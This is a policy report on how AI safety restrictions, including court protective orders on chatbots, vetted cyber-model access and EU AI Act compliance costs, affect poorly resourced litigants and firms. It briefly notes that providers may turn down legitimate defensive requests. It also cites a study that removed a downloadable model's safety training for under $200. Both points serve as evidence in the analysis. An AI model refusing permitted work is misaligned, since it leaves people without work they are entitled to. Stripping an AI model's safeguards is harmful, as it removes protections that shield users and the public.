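# Safety restrictions on AI use that widen gaps between well and poorly resourced actors

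## What a safety restriction is and how to tell whether it widens a gap

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Colorado barred both sides of an employment lawsuit from putting confidential documents into ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The employer already had contracts with AI providers, but the judge thought the former employee, who had no lawyer, probably couldn't afford an account that met the court's conditions.

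The order is a safety restriction, meaning a rule that allows an AI use only if the tool, the user or the organisation meets conditions meant to prevent harm. Hospitals, government departments, universities and AI companies also set such rules, to prevent serious harms such as a leaked medical file, a missed diagnosis or a cyberattack. Meeting the conditions takes money, staff, paperwork and sometimes the right nationality. Large organisations in rich countries are more likely to have these than individuals, small firms and poorer countries, so a rule that is worded the same for everyone can still allow some people to use AI and prevent others from using it. The resource gap is the difference between what well and poorly resourced actors can do, measured with and without a given restriction.

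The first question about a safety restriction is whether it widens a gap between well and poorly resourced actors. The second is whether that gap weakens the restriction, because people who cannot meet its conditions break it or stop believing that its maker had the right to set it. The two questions need separate evidence. Someone may resent a rule and still obey it, or approve of it and break it to meet a deadline.

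### What the conditions concern

Restrictions differ in what a person must show to satisfy them. The Colorado order requires contractual promises from the tool's provider about storing, reusing and passing on what users type. The judge applied that condition regardless of "the sophistication or apparent trustworthiness of the tool". Other rules concern performance, as when a hospital must test a diagnostic system on its own patients before doctors rely on it. Governments often approve the supplier, so that officials may use only products from companies that have passed a security review. AI companies check the user's identity and purpose before they unlock certain abilities. Access can also depend on nationality. In June 2026, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Fatimah,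 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

The distinction matters because poorer actors fail to meet these conditions for different reasons. An organisation with more money can usually buy a better contract, but to run a performance test it also needs enough cases to test on and someone able to judge the results. A small office can do little about a supplier that never applied for approval, and few people can change their nationality to satisfy a rule.

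Many schemes mix several conditions. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic decides who may use its models for advanced security work by weighing the nature of the work, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, the law where the applicant operates, the customers the work ultimately serves and the level of access requested. A rejected applicant may find it hard to tell which of these was decisive, or whether more money would have helped.

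### Accounts, self-hosted models and vetted access

Contract conditions can be understood only by comparison with the terms on which people ordinarily get AI. A consumer account is free or cheap and comes on standard terms, which may let the provider keep what the user types or train new models on it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely.

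Users who pay a monthly fee are still in this category. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though users may switch it off for new conversations. Even then, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates one of its answers, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also counts its paid Pro and Max plans as consumer products, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) changed the terms in July for consumer plans only.

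An enterprise account is covered by a negotiated or business contract that limits how the provider can store, train on and disclose the customer's data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises not to train by default on data from the company's business, education and healthcare plans, or from its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. But only "qualifying organizations" may choose how long OpenAI keeps their data, or have it keep none. The wording of a restriction therefore matters, because a small firm on a business plan could satisfy a rule against training on its documents but fail one that requires zero retention.

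A self-hosted model runs on the user's own machines, so nothing typed into it reaches an outside company. It has to be an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on suitable hardware. Self-hosting gives some poorly resourced users a way around a contract condition. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that the hardware for Magistral Small, a small open model, costs about $2,000 and pays for itself within three months compared with any of five leading commercial models.

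That estimate applies to an owner who keeps the machine busy. The machine costs the same however little its owner uses it, so it takes longer to pay for itself when used less. At one million tokens (fragments of words) a day, which is several novels' worth of text, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a break-even time of 8,772 days, or about 24 years, for a machine with the same graphics card.

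Self-hosting also means using a somewhat less capable model. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. These lags understate the gap for small users, because the strongest open models need large machines. Kimi-K2, an earlier model in the same series, needed 16 data-centre graphics cards, at about $240,000. A litigant or a village clinic with $2,000 to spend has to run a much weaker model.

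Vetted access means releasing a model or an ability only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for it in cybersecurity under the name "differential access". The aim is to help defenders more than attackers by verifying who users are, limiting what the model will do for them and logging their requests.

Anthropic's programme lets approved security professionals use its strongest models with fewer automatic blocks. Individuals need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and can join only the lowest of three tiers. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Daybreak, and reserves its upper tier for approved businesses. It tells applicants that a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee entry. Unlike a price, vetting can therefore exclude someone with plenty of money. A registered company with a security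 team will still find the checks easier than a freelancer will.

### Wider than what?

A claim that a rule widens a gap is incomplete without a stated baseline. In an invented example, two parties do the same task and an impartial assessor scores their results out of 100.

| Situation | Well-resourced party | Poorly resourced party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Unrestricted AI | 90 | 60 | 30 |
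| Restricted AI | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Compared with free use, the restriction widens the gap from 30 points to 50, because the poorer party's score drops by 20 while the richer party keeps its 90. Compared with the world before AI, both parties score ten points more and the gap is no wider. A critic who starts from free use and a defender who starts from the world before AI can both cite correct numbers and never settle their disagreement, because they are using different baselines.

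The right baseline depends on what the rule-maker would otherwise have done. If a court would have left chatbots alone, its restriction lowers the poorer party's score by 20 points. If it would have banned AI for confidential material altogether, the restriction raises each side's score by ten points. The scores also leave out the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Without the restriction, someone's personnel file may end up in a provider's training data, and the 20-point loss has to be weighed against that risk.

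Whether a restriction widens a gap can depend on how the gap is measured. As a ratio, the richer party's score is about 2.7 times the poorer's without AI, 1.5 times with free use and 2.25 times under the restriction, so by this measure the gap is smaller than it was before AI, even under the restriction.

Whether the parties compete also matters. A patient at a small hospital is better off when that hospital's score rises from 30 to 40, whatever happens at the large one. A litigant whose opponent scores 90 may gain nothing from the same ten-point increase, because the court has to decide between the two.

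The example assumes that AI helps the weaker party more. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, citing firm-level studies in which less experienced staff gained most from AI assistance. But those studies looked at people using AI as a tool, and the paper describes it as far from clear that the levelling effect would hold for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Suppose free use had taken the two parties to 100 and 40, a gap of 60. A rule that left them at 90 and 40, the same restricted scores as in the table, would then have narrowed the gap to 50.

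### Rules, prices, skills and machines

The parties in the table are 30 points apart even with unrestricted AI. This gap comes from differences in money, skill, staff and equipment, so lifting the restriction would not reduce it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a real example, in which research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems, although nothing forbids them from trying.

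Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent is available to someone and whether that person can use it. Availability depends on whether the agent is on sale, legal and possible to run where the person is. Being able to use it depends on its cost, the languages it supports and the skill it takes. A safety restriction affects the legal part of availability, while most of what people call the digital divide involves the other factors.

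The effects of a rule and of a price are easy to confuse, mainly because complying with a rule often costs money. The Colorado order sets no fee, but the plaintiff needs a paid enterprise account to meet it, whereas without the order he could use a free chatbot. If qualifying accounts were free, the order would hardly disadvantage him. The extra 20 points in the table therefore come from the rule and the price together, and either relaxing the condition or paying for a tool that meets it could remove them. When someone proposes scrapping a restriction because it is unfair, a subsidy may solve the same problem and keep the protection.

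Companies can also use the same methods for purposes other than safety. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, expect providers to ration AI as energy and network capacity run short, through price tiers, geographic limits and preferential terms for certain institutions. Someone who is denied access would find it hard to tell whether a tier is meant to save electricity or to stop hackers.

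Small users tend to lack money, staff and equipment all at once, and any of these could explain a low rate of AI use among them. Comparing them with large users therefore also doesn't settle whether a safety restriction widens the gap. Cases where one barrier falls and another stays provide better evidence. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who may win free access to an advanced model but still need the university's authorisation to use it.

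### Proposals for unequal access

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use at least one agent. Quality is how capable and reliable the agent is and which outside systems it can operate. Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once. A restriction may affect any of these. If a court order leads a litigant to switch from a leading chatbot to a small self-hosted model, quality falls but availability stays the same. A survey that measures only whether people "use AI" would miss this change.

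The same paper also suggests "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones or more of them. It leaves open whether a government should supply the agent or subsidise private services. Its first priority is measurement, because much of what would drive the inequality is still "largely unmeasured". It proposes indicators such as rates of use by income and region, and the difference in test performance between free and premium agents.

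*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that access to AI systems should become narrower and more conditional as their capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use models for learning anonymously, but these models would have deliberately limited abilities. Users of models for research and development would have to register and pass identity checks that become stricter as capability increases. Only vetted organisations could use the most advanced models, for approved purposes, and nobody could download them. Regulators or independent institutes would administer the tiers instead of the companies that build the models.

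The argument for the strict top tier is that a company can monitor, limit or withdraw a model it hosts but cannot control a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for under $200.

Toh and Jain's scheme would also build a gap into the rule. It assigns each system the highest tier that any criterion indicates, even if the declared purpose is harmless. So a rural clinic that wants a frontier model for its correspondence would have to qualify as a vetted organisation. Toh and Jain would reply that a lesser model is enough for correspondence, and they are probably right. Their reply is weaker when the task is hard and the other side has the stronger model.

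Crowcroft and colleagues take the strongest opposing view, that access to AI should become a civil right. They note that the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers according to risk but gives citizens no right of access.

Choosing between these positions requires records that few providers publish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of the costs and benefits of open and controlled release, leaves out the risk that a provider refuses people unfairly, which it lists as a limitation. It also lists data that would help, including how often providers turn down legitimate defensive requests and how long approved users take to put protections in place. Without such data, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a head start or never protected anyone.

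## Fixed compliance costs and the size of the organisation

Part of the cost of complying with a safety restriction stays the same however many people will use the tool. Economists call this the fixed compliance cost. For example, a lawyer has to read the AI provider's contract once, whether ten people or ten thousand will work under it. The fixed cost may also include testing a tool on local patients for a hospital, or a government security review for an AI supplier. It weighs most on small organisations because they have few users to spread it over.

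### The adoption threshold

Suppose an organisation has q users, each of whom gains g dollars a year from an AI tool that meets the rule. The organisation also pays a fixed compliance cost of F dollars a year. Its total gain is q × g, so adopting the tool pays only if q × g exceeds F, which is the same as

q > F/g.

In a hypothetical case, compliance costs a fixed $60,000 a year (F) and the tool is worth $1,500 a year per user (g), so an organisation needs 40 users to break even. The rule allows both a 10-user office and a 1,000-user organisation to use AI. The office would have to spend $60,000 to gain $15,000, so it goes without the tool. The larger organisation gains $1.5 million for the same $60,000, a cost of $60 per user.

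If the office's staff are inexperienced and gain twice as much from AI, the threshold drops to 20 users. Small offices can also share the fixed cost. If six 10-user offices comply together, each pays $10,000 for a gain of $15,000. A supplier can spread the cost in the same way by doing the compliance work once and selling the result to many small customers.

### When excluding a small office is worthwhile

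So far the model leaves out the reason for the rule. Let h be the expected harm per user per year from insecure use, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-100 yearly chance per user of a leak that does $200,000 of damage gives h = $2,000. Suppose the insecure tool is free and as useful as the compliant one, the compliant tool prevents all of this harm, and the harm falls on outsiders such as clients or patients. The office then has no selfish reason to avoid the insecure tool.

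Without the rule, the 10-user office gains $15,000 a year from the insecure tool. If the harm per user, h, is $2,000, its clients lose $20,000, so stopping the office leaves the office and its clients together $5,000 better off. If h is $300, the clients lose only $3,000, and stopping the office leaves them together $12,000 worse off. In general, excluding an organisation that is too small to comply is worthwhile only if the harm per user exceeds the gain per user, which is $1,500 here.

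The same arithmetic gives the rule's total effect on organisations of other sizes, counting gains, harm and compliance costs together.

| Users | Effect of the rule if h = $300 | Effect of the rule if h = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$12,000 | +$5,000 |
| 100 | −$30,000 | +$140,000 |
| 1,000 | +$240,000 | +$1,940,000 |

The 100-user organisation is over the threshold, so it complies in both cases. But when h is $300, it pays $60,000 to prevent $30,000 of harm, so a uniform rule can be wasteful even for organisations that can afford it. Compliance prevents more harm than it costs only when q × h exceeds F, which requires more than 200 users when h is $300.

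People who disagree about a restriction often disagree about h, which rule-makers seldom estimate per user. Evidence on F is better, though most of it comes from rules unrelated to AI.

### What firms of different sizes pay

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates what share of their wage bills American firms spend on compliance. It scores 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and combines the scores with government data on occupations and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by a narrow definition, and 3.33% by a broad one that includes taxes.

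The share that firms spend on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees and then falls, whereas fixed costs alone would make it fall steadily as firms grow. Firms with about 500 employees spend a share 47% higher than the smallest firms do and 18% higher than the largest do, so the smallest firms' share is about a fifth lower than the largest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to legal exemptions for small firms, which firms lose as they grow, and the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can hand compliance to specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of small firms played a part.

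Despite these results, a threshold may still harm small organisations. The study measures what existing firms spend on staff, and it doesn't separately capture the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which can keep newcomers out. Wage data also can't show whether a firm stayed out of a regulated activity because compliance cost too much. The 10-user office above, for example, would appear to have a light burden because it spends nothing on AI compliance.

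Exemptions for small organisations can outweigh the disadvantage that fixed costs cause them. An AI restriction with no exemption for small users, such as the Colorado court's order on confidential documents, will probably burden them more than these averages suggest.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is more similar to AI restrictions because it limits how organisations may collect, store and share personal data. It also covers AI tools that process such data.

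Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement in *Privacy & market concentration*. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, posing as a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so the standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

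Here large suppliers benefited from their customers' caution. A website that may be held responsible for its suppliers' conduct has reason to prefer a large supplier that seems likely to comply. A law firm choosing an AI provider under a confidentiality rule has a similar incentive, so a restriction on users can also concentrate the market for AI tools.

Most of this effect was short-lived. By the end of 2018 supplier numbers and concentration were back to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The recovery may reflect weak enforcement, as regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate that trend from the effect of weak enforcement.

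*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses a model much like the adoption threshold, in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds a fixed development cost, and the GDPR raises the cost and lowers the revenue. The paper tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

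The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little damage, but the drop in new apps did more. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law deterred apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about 32% of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay for them, not counting what they gain in privacy.

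The GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is based, so this study too lacks a group of unaffected apps. But launches also fell by half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

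The result probably applies best to small firms that build products on top of someone else's AI model. Like app developers, they can start cheaply but can't predict what will sell, so even a modest fixed cost may stop many of them from starting. It applies less well to the companies that train the largest models, whose computing bills are far larger than most compliance costs.

Compliance can also burden small firms more than large ones while costing the economy little. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared EU and US customers of a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than similar US firms. This was equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data, though the rise was smaller for larger firms. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total production costs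 rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures cover only running costs, not one-off costs or effects on innovation.

Estimates of the effect on profits vary more. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* summarises a 2022 study by Chen, Frey and Presidente of firms in 61 countries. Firms that sold to the EU lost 8% of their profits on average, small technology firms lost about twice that, and the largest technology companies had no significant loss. A later paper by Frey and Presidente put the fall in technology firms' profits at 2.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which cites the smaller figure, treats the total harm as modest and the greater harm to small firms as the robust finding.

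Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies report harm to firms, but also that researchers struggle to find control groups and that compliance and enforcement vary.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

Researchers have forecasts of what it costs to comply with laws about AI itself, but hardly any measurements. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, education and credit scoring. Lawmakers have delayed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), so nobody can yet have observed what full compliance costs.

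*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two estimates that recur in the literature, that bringing some systems into compliance costs up to €400,000 and that compliance adds up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, published three years before the EU adopted the final text of the AI Act. Both figures are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to what a typical firm would pay.

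An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, estimates that complying with the EU AI Act would cost a 50-person maker of high-risk AI €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. That yearly cost is up to €3,000 per worker. If it were fixed, a firm ten times the size would pay up to €300 per worker. The article argues against the Act, so its figures are better treated as the high end of a range.

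*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a calculation in which a 200% rise in compliance costs lowers a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. Tripling compliance costs would cut the margin by 20 points only if the startup already spent a tenth of its revenue on compliance, which few startups outside heavily regulated industries are likely to do.

The little survey evidence available suggests lower spending so far. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 47% of 15 respondents spent under ten hours a month working out and checking their duties under laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. However, only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements, so the low hours may mean that most of the work is still to be done.

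Firms must do much of that work before they can comply with any specific requirement. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, lists what an organisation has to establish first, including which AI systems it uses or supplies, its role in each, and who holds the documents. A multinational bank may already have legal and risk departments that can answer these questions.

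Cheap online "compliance checkers" now help small firms find out what the law requires, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). They can reduce the cost of this step, but firms still have to comply.

Many of the Act's duties fall on the companies that supply AI systems. For them, q in the threshold model is the number of customers. A supplier with too few customers leaves the market, and small users see the effect only as fewer products or higher prices.

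### Whether large firms want costly rules

Large firms might welcome compliance costs that push small competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the measure hurts its competitors more.

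A fixed compliance cost can benefit a large supplier by driving smaller ones out of business. Suppose one AI supplier has 1,000 customers and five others have 20 each, every customer brings in $1,500 a year, and a new rule costs each supplier $60,000. The small suppliers bring in only $30,000 each, so they close. If their 100 customers all move to the large supplier, it brings in another $150,000, a gain of $90,000 after the cost of the rule. It gains whenever more than 40 customers switch to it.

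The GDPR had some of the effects this argument predicts. Google and Facebook gained market share as suppliers to websites, at least for a time, and the largest technology companies kept their profits while smaller ones lost some. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) extends the concern to AI, where a few well-resourced companies already develop most of the leading models and compliance costs could entrench their position.

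Even where large firms benefit from these rules, the evidence that they wanted them is weak. Facebook doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017, but the amount is not evidence of what it lobbied for. In *GDPR's economic footprint*, Amazon asks for targeted reform of the GDPR and simpler certification for small companies. Meta held back an advanced model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and so gave up customers to its competitors. Salop and Scheffman's argument is consistent with such cases, because a large firm loses from a rule that costs it more than it gains in new business.

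Exemptions for small firms are harder to reconcile with Stigler's theory. If large firms wrote the rules to burden small ones, the rules would not exempt small firms, yet such exemptions are common enough in American regulation to show up in Trebbi and colleagues' data. A defender of Stigler could fairly reply that small firms also lobby and sometimes win, but a theory that fits both exemptions and their absence predicts little about when exemptions occur.

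Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The AI Act relies heavily on suppliers to assess their own systems, and an industry with influence over the standards might use it to make compliance cheap for everyone. This would lower the adoption threshold but weaken protection for the people the rule is meant to serve.

### Relief for smaller firms

Lawmakers usually respond to fixed costs by giving smaller firms lighter duties. Article 62 of the AI Act helps small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than 250 staff. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists among these forms of help training, official channels for questions, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

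Since 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has extended much of this relief to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. According to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by ACT, a trade body for app developers that lobbied for the change, these companies may use simplified technical documentation, which the bodies that certify AI systems must accept. They may scale their quality-management systems to their size. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* also lists capped fines.

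The American data offer some support for including mid-sized firms, since the share of wages spent on compliance peaks at around 500 employees, in the middle of the new category. But the relief leaves the underlying duties, such as risk management and formal assessment, unchanged, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

In the threshold model, simplifying duties is better than granting a full exemption where insecure use is dangerous, while exemption is better where insecure use is nearly harmless. Suppose that simpler paperwork cuts the fixed compliance cost, F, from $60,000 to $12,000 without weakening protection. The threshold falls to eight users, so the 10-user office complies and gains $3,000. An exemption would instead let the office use the insecure tool. Counting the harm to others, this would produce a net gain of $12,000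 if the harm per user, h, is $300, but a net loss of $5,000 if h is $2,000.

The number of staff is a poor guide to which case applies. In *Joint opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities objected to the wider relief. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, they warned that a company's size may not determine its AI risk, because AI can scale and act autonomously. For example, a ten-person company can sell a tool that screens millions of job applicants.

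Relief that stops at a fixed size also discourages growth. If it is worth €100,000 a year and ends at the 750th employee, a company with 749 employees has to expect expansion to bring in more than €100,000 a year to make it worthwhile. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, mostly from Europe, that finds unusually many firms below an efficient size and unusually few mid-sized ones. The Omnibus raised the limit, so the same disincentive now applies to larger companies.

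Some rules measure size by something other than staff numbers. India's data protection law lets the government reserve the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this the right approach if the government uses the power for that purpose.

Some proposals use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which of the most advanced AI models the rules cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $100 million to reach. It would extend the rules to anyone who modifies such a model using more than 15% of the original computing, or over $15 million worth. This would spare individuals and small organisations the burden. But a dangerous modification can cost far less. Researchers undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training for under $200.

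## Court orders that allow only AI tools with confidentiality contracts

Court orders on AI and confidential evidence apply the same rule to a self-represented litigant, who conducts a lawsuit without a lawyer, as to the opposing party. The litigant bears the whole fixed cost of compliance, often against a company that has spread the same cost over hundreds of users.

### Why companies fear handing over documents

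Before a civil trial in the United States, each side must give the other relevant documents and information, a process called discovery. An employee who sues over a dismissal can obtain internal emails, personnel files and notes of interviews with colleagues, most of which the employer would never publish. Judges therefore issue protective orders, which limit how the parties may use and share each other's confidential material. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who requests such an order must show "good cause".

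Someone who pastes a personnel file into a free chatbot may be adding it to the provider's training data, and the company that produced the file has no contract with that provider. A company can normally demand the return of a privileged letter it handed over by mistake, but a letter is hard to remove from a trained model. Protective orders also commonly require both sides to return or destroy confidential documents when the case ends, and a litigant can't promise to do that with a copy on the provider's servers.

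### The clause in *Morgan v. V2X*

Archie Morgan, a Black manager, sued V2X for discrimination and retaliation. V2X says it dismissed him after a workplace complaint and an investigation covering more than 30 witnesses. Both sides appeared to be using AI on the case. According to Morgan, V2X withheld an insurance policy it owed him until he named his AI tool and accepted limits on using it. He called this an unfair technological gap because V2X's lawyers kept their own AI systems. V2X then produced the policy, but the dispute over AI continued.

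V2X and Morgan agreed that the existing protective order needed a clause on AI, and each proposed one. V2X's clause would have limited a party without V2X's written permission to services that allowed deletion. A service could pass documents to another provider only if the party had checked that provider's security and contracts, and no tool could train on the documents. Morgan's clause would have required tools to run in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and barred any platform whose terms let the provider train on uploaded data or have its staff review it.

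The judge, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, accepted neither. She thought Morgan's wording dealt mainly with break-ins and too vaguely with what the provider itself might do. V2X's was better, but seemed written to fit V2X's own contracts with AI providers. The US District Court for the District of Colorado adopted its own clause on 30 March 2026. Nobody may put confidential information into an AI platform unless a contract binds the provider to three conditions:

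1. The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
2. It may not disclose inputs to third parties unless the service depends on it, and any such third party must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order.
3. It must let the user remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms.

The judge recognised that this would, for now, rule out most or all cheap and free mainstream tools for confidential material, and wrote that such a restriction "disadvantages pro se litigants" (people without lawyers). She therefore strongly cautioned both parties in a footnote against marking too many documents confidential. In another footnote she asked, but did not answer, how a litigant who can't afford expensive legal services and better AI will keep up with large firms that spend thousands of dollars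 on it.

The order restricted Morgan less than a comparison with unrestricted use suggests, because his own proposal would also have excluded a free chatbot on default terms. He may still use any chatbot for work that involves no confidential information, such as legal research or drafting witness questions from memory.

### Naming the tool and keeping the conversations private

The judge also gave Morgan ten days to name every AI platform on which he had used V2X's confidential information. Morgan had refused, relying on the work-product doctrine, which protects notes and drafts prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure to the other side. The judge agreed that the doctrine can protect Morgan's AI work. But Morgan had not explained how naming a tool would reveal his strategy, and V2X needed the name to find out whether its documents were at risk.

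Courts disagree about whether the conversations themselves have this protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a New York federal court refused it to a criminal defendant who had a lawyer but had used an AI tool on his own initiative, reasoning that the doctrine had historically shielded lawyers' thinking. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February, a Michigan federal court protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff without a lawyer. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, no court had previously decided whether an opponent could obtain such a litigant's chats. The Michigan court treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, so typing into it did not disclose anything to an adversary. Judge Braswell sided with *Warner* because the civil rules protect what any party prepares, and a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. The two rulings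 are compatible, since *Heppner* was a criminal case about someone who had a lawyer. But Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026), by a litigation partner at the law firm Akerman, treats the question of whether AI is a tool or a third party as unsettled. If judges extended *Heppner* to people without lawyers, companies could read their opponents' chats while their own lawyers' notes stayed private.

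### Blanket bans and orders that cover every document

Between 2025 and early 2026, at least five federal district courts issued or analysed AI clauses in protective orders, according to Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*. The simplest clause is a blanket ban. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, barred both parties from disclosing confidential data to any generative AI platform, with no exception for secure tools. Yet the order lets the plaintiff, Michael Fiorito, read the same documents on a public library computer if he deletes them after each session. He did not object to the wording, so the judge never had to explain why deleting files from a shared computer was better protection than a confidentiality contract.

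A blanket ban also takes AI away from the richer party. In the invented scores at the start of this report, that returns the parties to 80 and 30. The 50-point gap is the same as under a contract condition that only the richer party can meet, so the two rules could be about equally bad for a litigant who has to beat an opponent. In practice, a ban probably hurts an employer less than it hurts a former employee, because the employer's staff wrote most of the documents and know where to look.

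The plaintiff in *Warner* faced a similar ban. According to EDRM's *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2025), the court amended the protective order in October 2025 to prohibit uploading confidential documents to AI, giving its reasons at a hearing and not in the written decision. The plaintiff did not have to share their own AI work with the opponent, but could not use AI to read the opponent's confidential evidence.

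The widest order so far came from a case with lawyers on both sides, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, in which people living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City say its emissions injured them. An earlier order required "closed" AI tools for confidential documents, meaning tools in a secure environment that do not train on the documents for general use. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas extended that requirement to everything produced in discovery, confidential or not.

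The residents may therefore post a non-confidential document on a public website but may not paste it into an ordinary chatbot. They argued that the chatbot could do no more harm than the website. The judge replied that public AI tools could gather information on a new scale and that nobody could effectively get it back. This only partly answers them, since AI developers also train on public web pages. The difference in volume is more convincing, because few people would publish thousands of irrelevant pages, but a litigant has every reason to give them all to a chatbot and ask what matters.

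The residents also said the order would raise their costs. The judge rejected this because they had not tried to quantify the increase and because the rule put the same financial burden on both sides. The second reason overlooks that the same fixed cost is harder for a smaller party to bear. That may matter little in a class action whose lawyers expected large expenses, but it would matter more if judges copied the reasoning in cases like Morgan's. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, think the ruling's main message applies to all cases. The judge was more careful, relying on the facts that in this case the defendants belong to a critical infrastructure industry and disclosure might break privacy laws.

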